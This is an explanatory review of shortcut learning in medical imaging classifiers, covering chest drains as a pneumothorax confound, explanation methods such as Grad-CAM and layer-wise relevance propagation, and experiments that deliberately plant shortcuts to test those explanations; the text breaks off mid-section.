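# Testing whether explanation methods detect shortcut learning in medical imaging models by biasing the training data on purpose

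## Shortcut learning in medical images and the problem of checking an explanation

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can be fatal, and doctors usually detect it on a chest X-ray. A common treatment is a chest drain, a flexible plastic tube that passes through the chest wall and lets the air out. The drain is often prominent on X-rays taken afterwards. A model that learns to recognise pneumothorax from labelled X-rays can therefore get many answers right by detecting drains.

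*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of real use. In medical imaging, "shortcut" more often means the feature the rule relies on, which predicts the label in the training data but is not the clinical finding doctors want the model to detect. Other names for shortcut learning include spurious correlation, confounding and "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) traces medical shortcuts to sources including scanner artefacts, hospital workflows and demographic imbalances. Some shortcuts are easy to see, such as a surgeon's pen marks around a skin lesion, but *Localising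 Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes networks that pick up a patient's age, sex or race from cues no human reader would notice.

Explanation methods are supposed to expose such faults by showing what a prediction is based on. It is hard to check whether they do, but one way is to build a faulty model on purpose.

### The chest drain as a shortcut

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) made the drain problem widely known in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors repeatedly found pneumothoraces without a drain among the missed cases, then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one. The model's AUROC (the probability that it scores a random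 positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

Other groups soon measured the same effect. Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019), in *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*, trained a model on several hundred thousand X-rays and reported an AUROC of 0.94 for pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, reported that more than 70% of the pneumothorax cases in that study contained tubes, and that sensitivity, the share of true cases the model catches, fell by 13.2% on images without them.

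In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) found tubes in 74.9% of patients with a one-sided pneumothorax at a Munich hospital and in 12.7% of patients with none. They then varied which patients they compared. One of their prototypes reached an AUROC of up to 0.856 when every pneumothorax case had a tube and no control did. When the controls had tubes and the cases did not, it could not tell cases from controls. Images in which the shortcut feature points to the wrong label, as in the second comparison, are called conflicting cases. They give the most direct evidence of what a model depends on.

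A model that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax misses patients without a drain, who stand to gain most from a prompt diagnosis. A drain normally means that somebody has already found and treated the pneumothorax.

Training on images with drains does not always produce the fault. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial model trained to recognise 124 findings, including drains, and found no meaningful drop in performance on patients without a drain. Their test images came from the same population as the training images, so the result may not hold elsewhere. One of the models that Graf and colleagues built also scored the same with and without tubes. Newer systems still perform worse without drains, though sometimes only slightly. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray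 Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which six models trained on X-rays paired with text all did better on images with drains. In their own test of one of the six, the scores were 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

### Why ordinary test scores miss it

Developers usually split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set. Any association between chest drains and pneumothorax is therefore likely to appear in both sets, and a model that detects drains instead of pneumothorax can still score well on the test.

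Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network can solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three also work on any test set with the same layout, so a high score there doesn't show which one the network learned. When the experimenters moved the shapes to new positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by position.

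An overall AUROC can also hide a model's poor performance on cases without drains, because it is an average over the positive cases. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) repeated the drain experiment on CheXpert, a second public collection, and got AUROCs of 0.85 for cases with drains, 0.77 for cases without and 0.81 for an equal mixture. If four in five cases had drains, as in the test set that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues labelled, the overall AUROC would be about 0.83. The score rises as the test set becomes more biased, because the patients on whom the model does badly make up a smaller share of the average.

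Splitting the test set by whether the patient has a drain exposes the problem, but only if somebody has thought of drains and labelled them. Public collections mostly have disease labels that software extracted from radiology reports, with no record of drains. Explanation methods might fill this gap, since a developer could in principle look at an explanation and discover a shortcut that nobody had suspected.

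### The main kinds of explanation

The most common kind is the heatmap, also called a saliency or attribution map, which gives each pixel or region a score for its importance to one prediction. The simplest version uses gradients: it computes how much the model's score for a disease would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM works further inside the network, on the feature maps of a late layer, which are coarse grids recording where in the image the network has detected some pattern. In the notation of Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, lightly simplified, each feature map $F^k$ of height $H$ and width $W$ gets a weight

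$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{p,q}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F^k_{p,q}}$$

where $y$ is the model's raw score for the disease. The weight is the average effect on the score of a small increase in that feature map. The heatmap is then $\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k F^k\right)$, the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero, stretched to the size of the X-ray. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score itself and divides it backwards through the network, giving each unit a share according to its contribution to the layer above, until the shares reach the pixels. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The players here are regions of the image. SHAP hides regions in many combinations and credits each region with the average change in the score when it reappears.

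Concept methods score a feature that a person would recognise, such as a texture or a device, instead of single pixels. In one design, the user collects images that show the concept and images that do not, finds the direction in the model's internal activations that separates the two sets, and measures how the disease score changes along that direction. Another design finds features in the model's activations first and names the concepts afterwards. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, an AI auditor receives a row of X-rays, marked to show the patches where the feature is most active, and rates from 0 to 10 how specifically the feature detects a tube or drain.

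A counterfactual image is an edited copy of an X-ray in which only one thing has changed. The experimenter can remove the drain and see whether the prediction changes, or have a generator alter the image until the prediction flips, then look at what is different. Current editors often build on text-guided image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *RoentMod* (2025), which introduced an editor for chest X-rays, contrasts this approach with heatmaps, which experts must review by hand in large numbers to find a shortcut. Editing only one thing is difficult, because a generator that removes a drain may also alter the lung beside it.

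### Why a radiologist's outline does not settle the matter

Suppose a Grad-CAM map for a pneumothorax prediction highlights the edge of the collapsed lung. The model may be using the lung edge, or it may be using a chest drain and the map is wrong. Telling which is true requires knowing which features the model uses, and people want explanations of ordinary models because nobody knows this.

The usual substitute is to compare the heatmap with a radiologist's outline of the disease. The best-known example is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022). Two radiologists outlined the findings on CheXpert images to provide the reference, and three others marked the same images to measure human performance. Saporta and colleagues then scored seven heatmap methods by how much the highlighted area overlapped the reference outline and by how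 often the map's highest point fell inside it. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists, and for Grad-CAM the gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Newer models have not closed the gap with radiologists. On the same benchmark, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found the Grad-CAM peak inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, against 88.8% for radiologists.

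A low score has two possible causes, so these figures alone don't show how good the heatmaps are. The explanation method may misrepresent a model that does use signs of the disease, or it may correctly show that the model uses something else. In the second case, the heatmap scores poorly even though it gives developers the information they want.

A high overlap score can also mislead. The tip of a chest drain often lies in the same pocket of air that a radiologist would outline as the pneumothorax, so a map that follows the drain can overlap the outline well. A map can also score well by chance. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the highlighted area of each map, moved the box elsewhere on the image and scored it again. On the outlines from the Saporta benchmark, Grad-CAM averaged 0.598 by one of two overlap measures, while the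 best moved boxes averaged 0.606. The position of an enlarged heart is so predictable that a fixed box could find it every time on ChestX-ray14. The radiologists' own markings scored higher than their moved copies on more findings than Grad-CAM did, so it is possible to pass the test.

Akter and colleagues showed that a heatmap's overlap with the tumour can improve without a matching improvement in faithfulness, meaning how well the map reflects what affects the model's output. They trained a brain tumour classifier with an extra objective that rewards consistent heatmaps. The share of maps with their peak inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. They also tested faithfulness by deleting or restoring pixels in order of their importance on the map and recording the model's output. Of the three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. These measures are also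 imperfect, because the result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, and the altered images may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

Plausible maps are also poor evidence that a particular prediction is right. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest region and tested whether this separated the convolutional network's true positives from its false positives. The AUROC was 0.484, close to chance, at the hospital that supplied the training data. At two hospitals in Hanoi it was 0.618, below the 0.685 that the model's own confidence achieved.

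*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) sets a stricter standard: a map must overlap the finding better than displaced boxes do, and covering the highlighted patches must change the model's output. Every medical vision-language model in its audit failed at least one test, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed them all. Passing these tests is better evidence than overlap alone, but if a patch contains both the drain and the lung edge, covering it removes both, and the experimenter still does not know which one the model relied on.

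### Creating the fault on purpose

Researchers can get round the problem by creating the shortcut themselves. They choose a feature, such as the drain, and select the training patients so that it predicts the label. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses training data in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* uses data in which all of them do. A model trained on biased data may not use the shortcut, so before running the explanation method the researchers must confirm that the model's predictions depend on the drain, for example by testing it on cases where the drain and the label conflict. If the explanation then gives no sign of the drain, it has missed a known fault. The researchers also need a control model, trained in the same way on data in which drains do not predict the label,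 because a method that points to the drain in every X-ray would pass the first test without detecting anything about the model.

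## Creating a known shortcut by removing patient groups

To create a shortcut, an experimenter first sorts the training images into four groups, by whether the patient has the disease and whether the image shows the shortcut feature. If the disease is pneumothorax and the feature is a chest drain, patients with both or neither fit the shortcut, and patients with only one conflict with it. The more conflicting cases the experimenter removes, the better the drain predicts the label.

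### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A hospital has 2,000 chest X-rays:

| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| No pneumothorax | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Some patients without a pneumothorax have a drain because doctors also use drains to remove fluid from around the lung.

Suppose a model learns only the rule "drain means pneumothorax". It is right about the 700 images that show both and the 900 that show neither, which is 1,600 of the 2,000 images, or 80%. If the experimenter removes the 300 pneumothorax images without a drain, the same rule is right for 1,600 of 1,700 images, or 94%. If the experimenter also removes the 100 images that show a drain but no pneumothorax, the rule is right for all 1,600 that remain.

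The small increase from 94% to 100% matters because at 100%, signs in the lung no longer add to accuracy on the training set. At 94%, no patient without a drain has a pneumothorax, so the model can ignore the lungs in those images. But one in eight of the 800 images with a drain shows no pneumothorax, so the model can still improve by using signs in the lung.

On a test set with 100 images from each of the four groups, the rule gets 200 of 400 right, or 50%, about the same as random guessing. But the rule gets every image right in the two groups that fit the shortcut and every image wrong in the two that conflict with it, while guessing gets about half right in each group. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, is therefore 0% for the rule and about 50% for guessing.

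Removing patients also changes the prevalence of the disease, the share of images that show it. Prevalence starts at 50%. Removing the 300 images with the disease lowers it to 41% (700 of 1,700), and then removing the 100 images without the disease raises it to 44% (700 of 1,600).

Real datasets can be similar. Among the one-sided pneumothorax cases and controls that Rueckel and colleagues collected in Munich, the drain rule would be right for 84% of images before any patients were removed. Pneumothorax appeared in 23% of the images, a smaller share than in the invented example, so a model that never reported it would be right for 77%.

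### Four ways to plant a shortcut

The most direct design removes both groups of conflicting cases. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) did this with breast MRI scans from a collection of more than 900 patients, all of whom had cancer. Each scan consists of about 250 slices, and the models had to distinguish slices with a tumour from slices without one. In one experiment, all the tumour slices came from patients scanned at a magnetic field strength of 1.5 tesla, and all the tumour-free slices came from patients scanned at 3 tesla. A model could therefore classify every training image correctly by recognising the type of scanner. Both networks reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the same bias, but 52% and 55% on images from 150 patients set aside at random beforehand.

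This design is realistic because every image is a real, unaltered scan. Nearly complete separation can also occur in real datasets, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* points to a widely used COVID-19 collection in which almost all the positive X-rays came from one source and the negative ones from other hospitals. The weakness of the design is that the experimenter knows which feature predicts the label but not which pixels carry that feature. Field strength affects the whole image, and people cannot tell scans taken at the two field strengths apart by eye. A drain has a definite position, but somebody has to outline it before checking a heatmap against it.

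Resampling keeps some of the conflicting cases and sets their share to a chosen level. In *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Their training set had 10,400 images of women without an effusion, 10,400 of men with one, and 546 in each of the two conflicting groups. Sex therefore predicted the label in 95% of cases, though the set was evenly split by both sex and disease. Resampling left them with a much smaller training set of 21,892 images, drawn from about 100,000.

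In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen used a weaker link between drains and pneumothorax. A drain was present in 75% of their pneumothorax cases and 25% of the others. Even so, their standard network reached an AUROC of 0.995 on test cases that fitted the shortcut and 0.23 on cases that conflicted with it. An AUROC below 0.5 means the model tends to rank healthy patients above sick ones.

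Resampling is closer to ordinary hospital data than complete removal, because a real association nearly always has exceptions. It also lets experimenters test how strong a correlation must be before a model uses it, which depends on the feature. In the follow-up to the 2024 benchmark, Müller and Berens varied how many of the images with the feature also showed the disease, from 70% to 98%. At each level they measured how much various corrections improved the model on cases that went against the correlation, an indirect sign of how much the shortcut had harmed the model. When sex was the shortcut, several corrections already helped between 70% and 85%. When the shortcut was an artificial filter on eye scans, gains appeared only at around 90%, and at 98% they reached 40 to 50 percentage points of AUROC.

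A different design excludes a whole type of tissue or patient from both classes. A pathologist could, for instance, leave all slides with necrosis, or dead tissue, out of both the tumour and the healthy images. In the drain example, this would mean removing all 800 images with a drain, which leaves 300 with a pneumothorax and 900 without. The model then cannot learn to link drains to either label, and the experimenter cannot know in advance how it will respond to one. It may ignore the drain or confuse it with a feature it learned in training. This design is realistic, since training collections often lack some kinds of patient, and the experimenter can see where the missing tissue lies in a test image. But the exclusion alone doesn't show that the model has a fault, so the experimenter must find out how the model responds to the missing type before testing whether an explanation reveals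 that response.

The remaining design keeps all the patient groups and adds an artefact to the images. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to sort hand X-rays into five stages of bone development. In one version they put a hospital tag on the training images from the pre-puberty stage, and in others they used a striped pattern or blurred the background. They chose artefacts with a known position so that they could say exactly what a correct heatmap would highlight.

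Other added features cover the whole image. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added small squares to represent hospital tags and treatment devices, and random noise across the image to represent the effects of scanners and scanning protocols. With noise, the experimenter still knows exactly what changed, but a heatmap has no specific region to highlight.

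Pasting also makes it easier to measure the effect of correlation strength. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, first resampled patients, but noted that this makes different levels of correlation hard to compare because each level uses different patients. They then applied a smoothing filter at one of two strengths to each image, and changed the correlation by varying which images received which strength while keeping the same set of patients.

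Shortcuts pasted into images are less realistic. A tag in the corner of a hand X-ray lies away from the bones that a radiologist would examine, but a chest drain can overlap the disease itself, which makes the two harder to separate in a heatmap.

### Side effects of removal and how to control for them

Removing patients changes more than the correlation. If the biased model does badly on new patients, the reason may be the shortcut, or it may be that the model had fewer images to learn from. The remedy is to train comparison models on other selections from the same images. Continuing the invented example, the experimenter could use these training sets:

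| Training set | Pneumothorax, drain | Pneumothorax, no drain | Other, drain | Other, no drain | Drain rule right | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conflicting cases removed | 700 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 100% | 44% |
| 400 images removed at random | 560 | 240 | 80 | 720 | 80% | 50% |
| Drain made uninformative | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 50% | 50% |
| Biased set, cut to match | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 100% | 50% |

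Removing 400 images at random shows how much harm the loss of data does by itself. But a model trained on the remaining images cannot serve as the control model, because the drain still predicts the label in 80% of cases and the model may well use it. The control model needs a training set in which the same proportion of patients have a drain in both classes. If the classes are also equal in size, the hospital's images allow a set of at most 800, because only 100 patients without pneumothorax have a drain and only 300 with pneumothorax lack one. For a fair comparison, the biased set must therefore be cut to 800 images as well.

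Jabbour and colleagues followed this approach with a hospital cohort of 1,296 patients. In their experiments on heart failure, each biased training set had a control set of similar size and prevalence in which the shortcut feature did not predict the disease. When sex was the shortcut, for example, the biased set had 479 training examples, 13% with heart failure, and the control set had 457, 10% with heart failure. On unbiased test patients, the AUROC was 0.66 for the biased model and 0.81 for the control model.

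Matching the number of patients may not be enough, because the number of images can still differ. In Won and colleagues' field-strength experiment, the biased training set and one of the three unbiased baselines each had 400 patients. But the biased set contained 9,562 images and the baseline 19,252, since each patient in the biased set supplied only one kind of slice. The two networks still reached 77% and 79% on the test patients when trained on the smallest baseline, which had 6,490 images, so a shortage of images cannot explain a fall to nearly 50%.

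A change in prevalence can also be mistaken for an effect of the shortcut. A model trained on data where the disease is rarer tends to give everyone lower scores, so at a fixed cut-off it will miss more cases even if it never uses the drain. The experimenter can prevent this by resampling to keep overall prevalence the same, as in the last two rows of the table.

The shortcut is the difference in pneumothorax prevalence between patients with a drain and patients without one. In the full invented collection, 87.5% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, against 25% of patients without one. Ordinary training rewards scores that match these frequencies. If an X-ray gives no clear sign either way, the best score is 0.875 with a drain and 0.25 without one.

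Kina and Petersen treat shortcut learning as a problem of these differing starting points. Suppose a model gives a score $r$ to a patient from group $g$, in which the prevalence is $\pi_g$. They convert it to the score $r'$ that would be appropriate at a common prevalence $\pi^*$. The conversion is simplest in terms of odds, meaning a probability divided by one minus that probability. It multiplies the odds of the score by the odds of the common prevalence and divides by the odds of the group's own prevalence:

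$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

With $\pi^*$ set to 0.5, the uninformative scores of 0.875 and 0.25 both become 0.5, so the presence or absence of a drain no longer shifts the score. The correction method builds on this idea by adjusting each group's scores separately on validation data. It brought the standard network's AUROC to 0.73 both on cases that fitted the shortcut and on cases that conflicted with it. The network must therefore have encoded signs of pneumothorax as well as drains.

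The model relies on the drain but may also use other features, so when it is used to test explanations, a heatmap that also highlights the lung edge may be correct. If the experimenter removes every conflicting case, $\pi_g$ becomes 1 for patients with a drain and 0 for the rest, and the formula divides by zero. It is then impossible to tell from the data how much weight the lung should get once the drain is taken into account.

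Errors in the feature labels are a more serious problem than their small effect on the training data suggests. Suppose the labeller of the invented collection misses 5% of the drains and marks a drain in 5% of the images without one. An experimenter who removes all the apparent conflicting cases will keep 1,540 images, of which 20 are really conflicting cases. The drain rule is then right in 98.7% of the training images instead of 100%.

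Labelling errors affect the test set far more. Of the 100 images that show a drain but no pneumothorax, the labeller correctly marks a drain in 95. It also wrongly marks a drain in 45 of the 900 images that have neither. If the experimenter draws test cases from these 140 images, about a third will contain no drain. A model that relies on drains will classify those images correctly, so its reliance will look weaker than it is. The errors have the most effect here because images with a drain but no pneumothorax are the smallest group, and the false entries come from the largest.

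Published drain labels vary in quality. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students with no experience of medical images label drains after studying reference material. The students worked independently, then reviewed the images they disagreed on and discarded any they still could not agree on. Kina and Petersen used these labels to train a drain detector, which reached an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images. They then kept only images whose detector scores fell within the range of the top or bottom tenth of validation scores. This should reduce labelling errors, but it probably also favours drains that are easy to see, which are easier for a model to learn as a shortcut than average ones.

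Removing patients may also change other features of the training set. People with a small pneumothorax often need no drain, so removing the pneumothorax cases without a drain could leave a training set in which the disease is unusually severe. The model might then miss mild cases because it was not trained on any, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the misses to reliance on the drain. Experimenters can check for this by comparing the removed patients with those who stay. Rueckel and colleagues recorded the width of the air gap, which allows this comparison for their evaluation images. Among one-sided cases with a drain, the gap was under 1 cm in 40% and over 2 cm in 28%, compared with 41% and 32% among those without a drain. Removing the cases without a drain would therefore hardly change the mix of sizes in this collection. One likely reason is that a drain shrinks the pneumothorax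 it treats, so an X-ray taken afterwards no longer shows how severe the case was at first.

Some patient features are hard to separate. Jabbour and colleagues trained a network to predict from a chest X-ray whether a patient had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, and it reached an AUROC of 0.70. Predicting from the patient's age alone gave the same AUROC. Grad-CAM maps of the network highlighted joints and the edges of bones, which suggests that it was estimating age. If an experimenter removes patients to make insurance a shortcut, age is likely to become a shortcut too. A heatmap that highlights bone might then accurately describe the model, but the experimenter could mark it as a failure because bone has no obvious link to insurance.

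Balancing the other known features before training reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because experimenters can only balance recorded features. Fay et al. (2025) made sex a shortcut for pleural effusion in *MIMM-X* and warned that two further features might still act as hidden correlates. Pasting an artefact onto randomly chosen images avoids this problem because the choice of images does not depend on the patient.

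### Confirming that the model relies on the shortcut

Researchers often confirm that a model uses the planted feature by comparing its results on three test sets: one with the same correlation as the training data, one with no correlation, and one with the correlation inverted, so that most images are conflicting cases. In Müller and colleagues' experiment on pleural effusion and sex, the uncorrected model had AUROCs of 0.985, 0.805 and 0.458, respectively. A model that used only disease signs should score about the same on all three sets.

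These figures also give a rough idea of how much the model relied on sex. If 95% of the sick patients and 5% of the healthy ones have a feature, a model that uses only that feature has an AUROC of 0.95. With the correlation inverted, its AUROC is 0.05. The actual model scored higher than this on both sets, so it must have used signs of disease too. Its AUROC of 0.458 on the inverted set is close to chance because the signs of disease and the shortcut pointed to opposite diagnoses and nearly cancelled out, not because the model had learned nothing about effusions.

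A test set with no correlation can be misleading by itself. In the follow-up by Müller and Berens, the uncorrected model scored 0.79 both on CheXpert's original test set and on a version in which sex and effusion were unrelated, so these two scores gave no sign of a shortcut. The shortcut became clear on the inverted set, where the model scored 0.46. It was also clear from a comparison with a model trained on data in which the rare groups appeared repeatedly to weaken the link between sex and effusion. That model scored 0.88 on the set with no correlation, 0.09 higher than the uncorrected model.

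Jabbour and colleagues added a check that works on a single unbiased test set. They measured how well the model's heart failure score predicted the patient's sex or body mass index. If that feature is unrelated to heart failure in the test set, the score from a model that ignores the feature should predict it with an AUROC near 0.5. A higher AUROC means that the score partly reflects the feature.

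All these checks compare different patients, so differences in severity or age can distort them. Changing the feature within one image avoids this. Adebayo and colleagues turned the idea into a number called the spurious score. They start with images that don't contain the artefact and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it. They add the artefact to each and count how many now move into that class. In slightly simplified notation, the score for an artefact $c$ and its associated class $j$ is

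$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(\hat{y}(x_{+c}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the class that the model predicts for the original image $x$, and $x_{+c}$ is the same image with the artefact added. Suppose a bone-age model assigns 500 X-rays to classes other than pre-puberty. If 450 of them change to pre-puberty when the experimenter adds the hospital tag, the score is 0.9.

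Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on an artefact if its score was above 0.85. A model counted as normal, and could serve as a control, only if it scored below 0.1 for each of the three artefacts and every class. The threshold for controls is strict because a tag might push any network's predictions towards some class simply by being unfamiliar. If the control model's predictions barely change when the tag appears, the large effect on the biased model must come from what the biased model learned.

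The two thresholds are conventions with a wide gap between them. A model with a score of 0.5 fits neither category, though the results on pleural effusion suggest that partial reliance may well be common. The score also counts only images whose predicted class changes. If adding a tag raises the probability of pre-puberty from 5% to 45% but another class remains more probable, the image counts as unaffected. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) instead measures the change in the model's confidence, which would detect this shift.

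A spurious score is easy to compute for a tag, because the experimenter already has the code that pastes it. It is harder to compute for a shortcut made by removing patients, because a feature such as a drain can't be pasted convincingly with a few lines of code. The *Fast Diffusion* experiments instead use an image generator to add or remove the suspected feature in a balanced test set. The evidence is then only as good as the generator. It also becomes circular if the method under test uses the same generator to produce its explanations, because one editing fault could affect both the explanation and the evidence used to judge it. Real conflicting cases involve different patients, but they avoid these problems because they don't need a generator.

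### When the model ignores the planted feature

Sometimes the checks show that models rely little or not at all on the planted feature. Won and colleagues tried more than 100 features and reported several that the models made little use of, even though they completely separated the classes in the training data. When the training set's tumour slices came only from white patients and its tumour-free slices only from Asian patients, the two networks still scored 72% and 71% on the unbiased test set. They scored 71% and 69% when the planted feature was menopausal status, and 74% and 77% when it was the type of planned surgery. The smallest unbiased baseline scored 77% and 79%. The gaps are small, and part of the gap for ethnicity may be due to the size of the training set, which had only 4,974 images.

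A feature may also be too hard for a model to detect. Jabbour and colleagues built three versions of their filter shortcut, which a network could recognise with AUROCs of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.98. Each filter matched the heart failure label perfectly in the biased training data. The two easier filters clearly harmed the model's performance on unbiased patients, but the hardest did not. Training a detector for the feature is therefore a sensible first step, though a detectable feature may still have no measurable effect. A network recognised pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.97, yet the model trained on data in which pacemakers matched heart failure perfectly did no worse than its control on unbiased patients. The training set had only about 40 patients with heart failure and the test set had 111 patients in total, so the experiment may have been too small to reveal an effect.

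If the checks do not show that the model uses the planned shortcut, the model cannot be used to test explanation methods. Suppose the experimenter assumes that it uses pacemakers and runs Grad-CAM. If the map highlights the heart but not the pacemaker, the experimenter records a missed shortcut, although the map may be right. If the map highlights the pacemaker, the experimenter records a success, although the result may be a false alarm, meaning an explanation that points to a shortcut the model does not use. This scoring would reward methods that highlight any conspicuous object and penalise accurate ones. The experimenter has to strengthen the correlation, enlarge the training set or choose a feature that is easier to detect, then retrain the model and repeat the checks.

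## The case that heatmaps and concept maps reveal a planted shortcut

Supporters of heatmaps and concept methods argue that these methods can expose a shortcut nobody has suspected or labelled, which a test on conflicting cases cannot do. If a tumour classifier depends on a mark in the corner of its images, the heatmap should highlight that corner, and a pathologist should see from a single image that something is wrong. Three studies between 2020 and 2023 supported this argument using planted shortcuts and other deliberate faults, first in microscope images of tissue and then in chest X-rays.

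### Dividing a prediction among the pixels

Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain classifiers that detect tumours in stained tissue. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) had introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. As it divides the model's output $f(x)$ for an image $x$ backwards through the network, the relevance scores in each layer must add up to the same total as those in the layer above, so the pixel scores add up to the output itself:

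$$f(x) = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 consists of the pixels.

Many ways of dividing the relevance satisfy this condition. The basic one follows the contributions that the units made during the prediction. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ik}$ to unit $k$, it contributes $a_i w_{ik}$ to that unit's input. On the way back, it receives the same proportion of unit $k$'s relevance:

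$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

A unit usually feeds several units in the next layer, and its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them.

Suppose a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 3, 2 and −1, which total 4. The basic rule assigns its inputs 4.5, 3 and −1.5, which add to 6. The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. Hägele and colleagues therefore added a constant to the denominator in the final classification layer. In the convolutional layers below it, they divided relevance among the positive contributions only, which would give 3.6, 2.4 and 0 in the example.

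Under the positive-only rule, each backward step multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and *When Explanations Lie* (2019) shows that a long product of such matrices converges to a rank-one matrix. A rank-one matrix produces the same pattern, apart from its overall scale and sign, whatever scores it starts from, so the heatmap could look much the same whatever the upper layers had learned. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that these maps are insensitive to randomising the network's parameters, but argues that they are still reliable by the standard of occlusion tests, which cover parts of an image and record the effect on the output. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), relevance propagation can also give a nonzero score to an input that has no effect on the output.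 These doubts make the comparison with a control model especially important for this method.

### Faults planted in tumour classifiers

Hägele and colleagues studied skin melanoma, breast cancer and lung cancer, mainly using images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. A pathologist marked areas of tumour and other tissue, and the team cut these areas into patches of 200 by 200 pixels. For each cancer, they trained a separate GoogLeNet, a standard image network, to recognise tumour patches.

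The team first biased the labels. In a separate set of 2,116 breast tissue images, they labelled each image only by the cell at its centre. To strengthen the effect, they left out the random shifts they normally applied to training images. Averaged across the whole held-out test set, the resulting model's heatmaps concentrated on the centre. Shifting the training images to counter the bias spread the relevance more evenly and raised the AUROC by 5%.

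Looking at the centre is a sensible rule for this dataset, because the centre cell decides the label. The rule fails on other tissue images, where cancer cells can be anywhere, and the biased model sometimes missed them. This is the best supported of the three results, because it has a comparison model, a measurement over many images and separate evidence of harm. It also partly reduces the worry about the positive-only rule, because the heatmaps changed with the training.

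For the second fault, the experimenters planted a shortcut by replacing a square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every cancer patch with a single colour close to those of the tissue stain. The square took up 25 of the patch's 40,000 pixels and was hardly visible in some images. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the test set, and its heatmaps highlighted the square instead of the tissue. Averaging the heatmaps of all images in a class showed the same pattern.

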